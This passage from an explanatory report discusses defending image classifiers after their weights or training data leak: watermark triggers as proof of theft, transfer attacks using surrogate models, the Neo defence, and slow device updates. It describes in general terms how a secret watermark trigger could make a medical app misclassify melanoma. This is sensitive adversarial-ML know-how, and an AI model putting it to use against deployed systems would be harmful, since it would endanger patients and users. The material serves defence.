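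In tests on twelve combinations of model and dataset, at least 80% of the marked pictures produced the chosen answer. The researchers count anything above 40% as evidence of copying, since unrelated models gave that answer far less often. When they had plenty of suitable images, the watermark lowered accuracy by less than 1 point. With no images or list of labels, it lowered accuracy by up to 12.76 points, which is a large loss for a measure that doesn't prevent theft.

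A watermark does not stop adversarial examples, because an attacker can run PGD on a watermarked model as easily as on any other. It also adds a small risk. In one demonstration, the mark made a skin cancer app label a melanoma as a nevus, an ordinary mole. Anyone who learned the secret mark could cause the same mistake in the genuine app without computing an adversarial example.

A watermark can also stop working as proof. Huang, Zheng and colleagues warn in their 2026 overview of phone models that a thief could disrupt a model's response to the watermark by converting the model to another format, encrypting it or altering the app's inputs and outputs. In the THEMIS tests, however, the watermarks survived three kinds of attempt to copy a model without them. An operator could use a surviving watermark to support a takedown request like the one NovelAI's maker sent to GitHub, but cannot use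 it to make anyone delete a private copy.

### When only the training data has leaked

If the weights are still secret, Neo's filter has no leaked version to compare with the current one. The operator could train surrogates on the leaked images and compare those with the current model instead, but nobody seems to have tested this. Retraining with hidden pictures and no filter would probably help little, because attacks often transferred between Neo's versions.

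A useful first step is to measure how much the leak helps an attacker. The operator can train one set of surrogate models on the leaked images and another on similar public images, attack the product with both, and compare the success rates. If the rates are similar, the leak has added little danger. If the leaked images work much better, the operator has good reason to limit queries, add a second check or switch to an adversarially trained model. The operator can also search the dataset for missing classes and rare conditions, as an attacker might, and collect new images to fill those gaps.

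The operator of a face recognition system can make leaked templates much less useful by replacing the model and recalculating every template, but this doesn't make leaked photographs any less useful.

A leak of both weights and data would undermine Neo, which assumes that the attacker has too few images to train a good version of the model from scratch. With the full dataset, an attacker could add their own hidden images and train many versions to practise attacks on. Shan and colleagues did not test this case.

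### Products that customers already own

Neo also depends on keeping the current version secret, which is impossible for an ordinary phone app that contains its own model. An update forces the attacker to extract the new model, but many pictures made with the old model could still fool the new one.

Cameras and other devices may also keep running the old model long after a fix exists. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an army would need days to weeks to develop a response to an attack it had noticed, then hours to send out new software and weeks to train its staff. Consumer products can take much longer, because some owners never install updates. If every camera started with the old model and a tenth of those still running it were updated each week, 43% would still be running it after eight weeks.

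Until the devices have updated, the operator can move important decisions, such as a bank's face check, to a server and refuse results from old versions of the app. That won't help a car, which has to run its model on board. The carmaker has to rely on the car's other sensors and on tracking until the new model arrives. If a camera can't receive updates, its maker has to choose adversarial training or extra sensors before selling it, and pay for them even if nobody ever steals the model.
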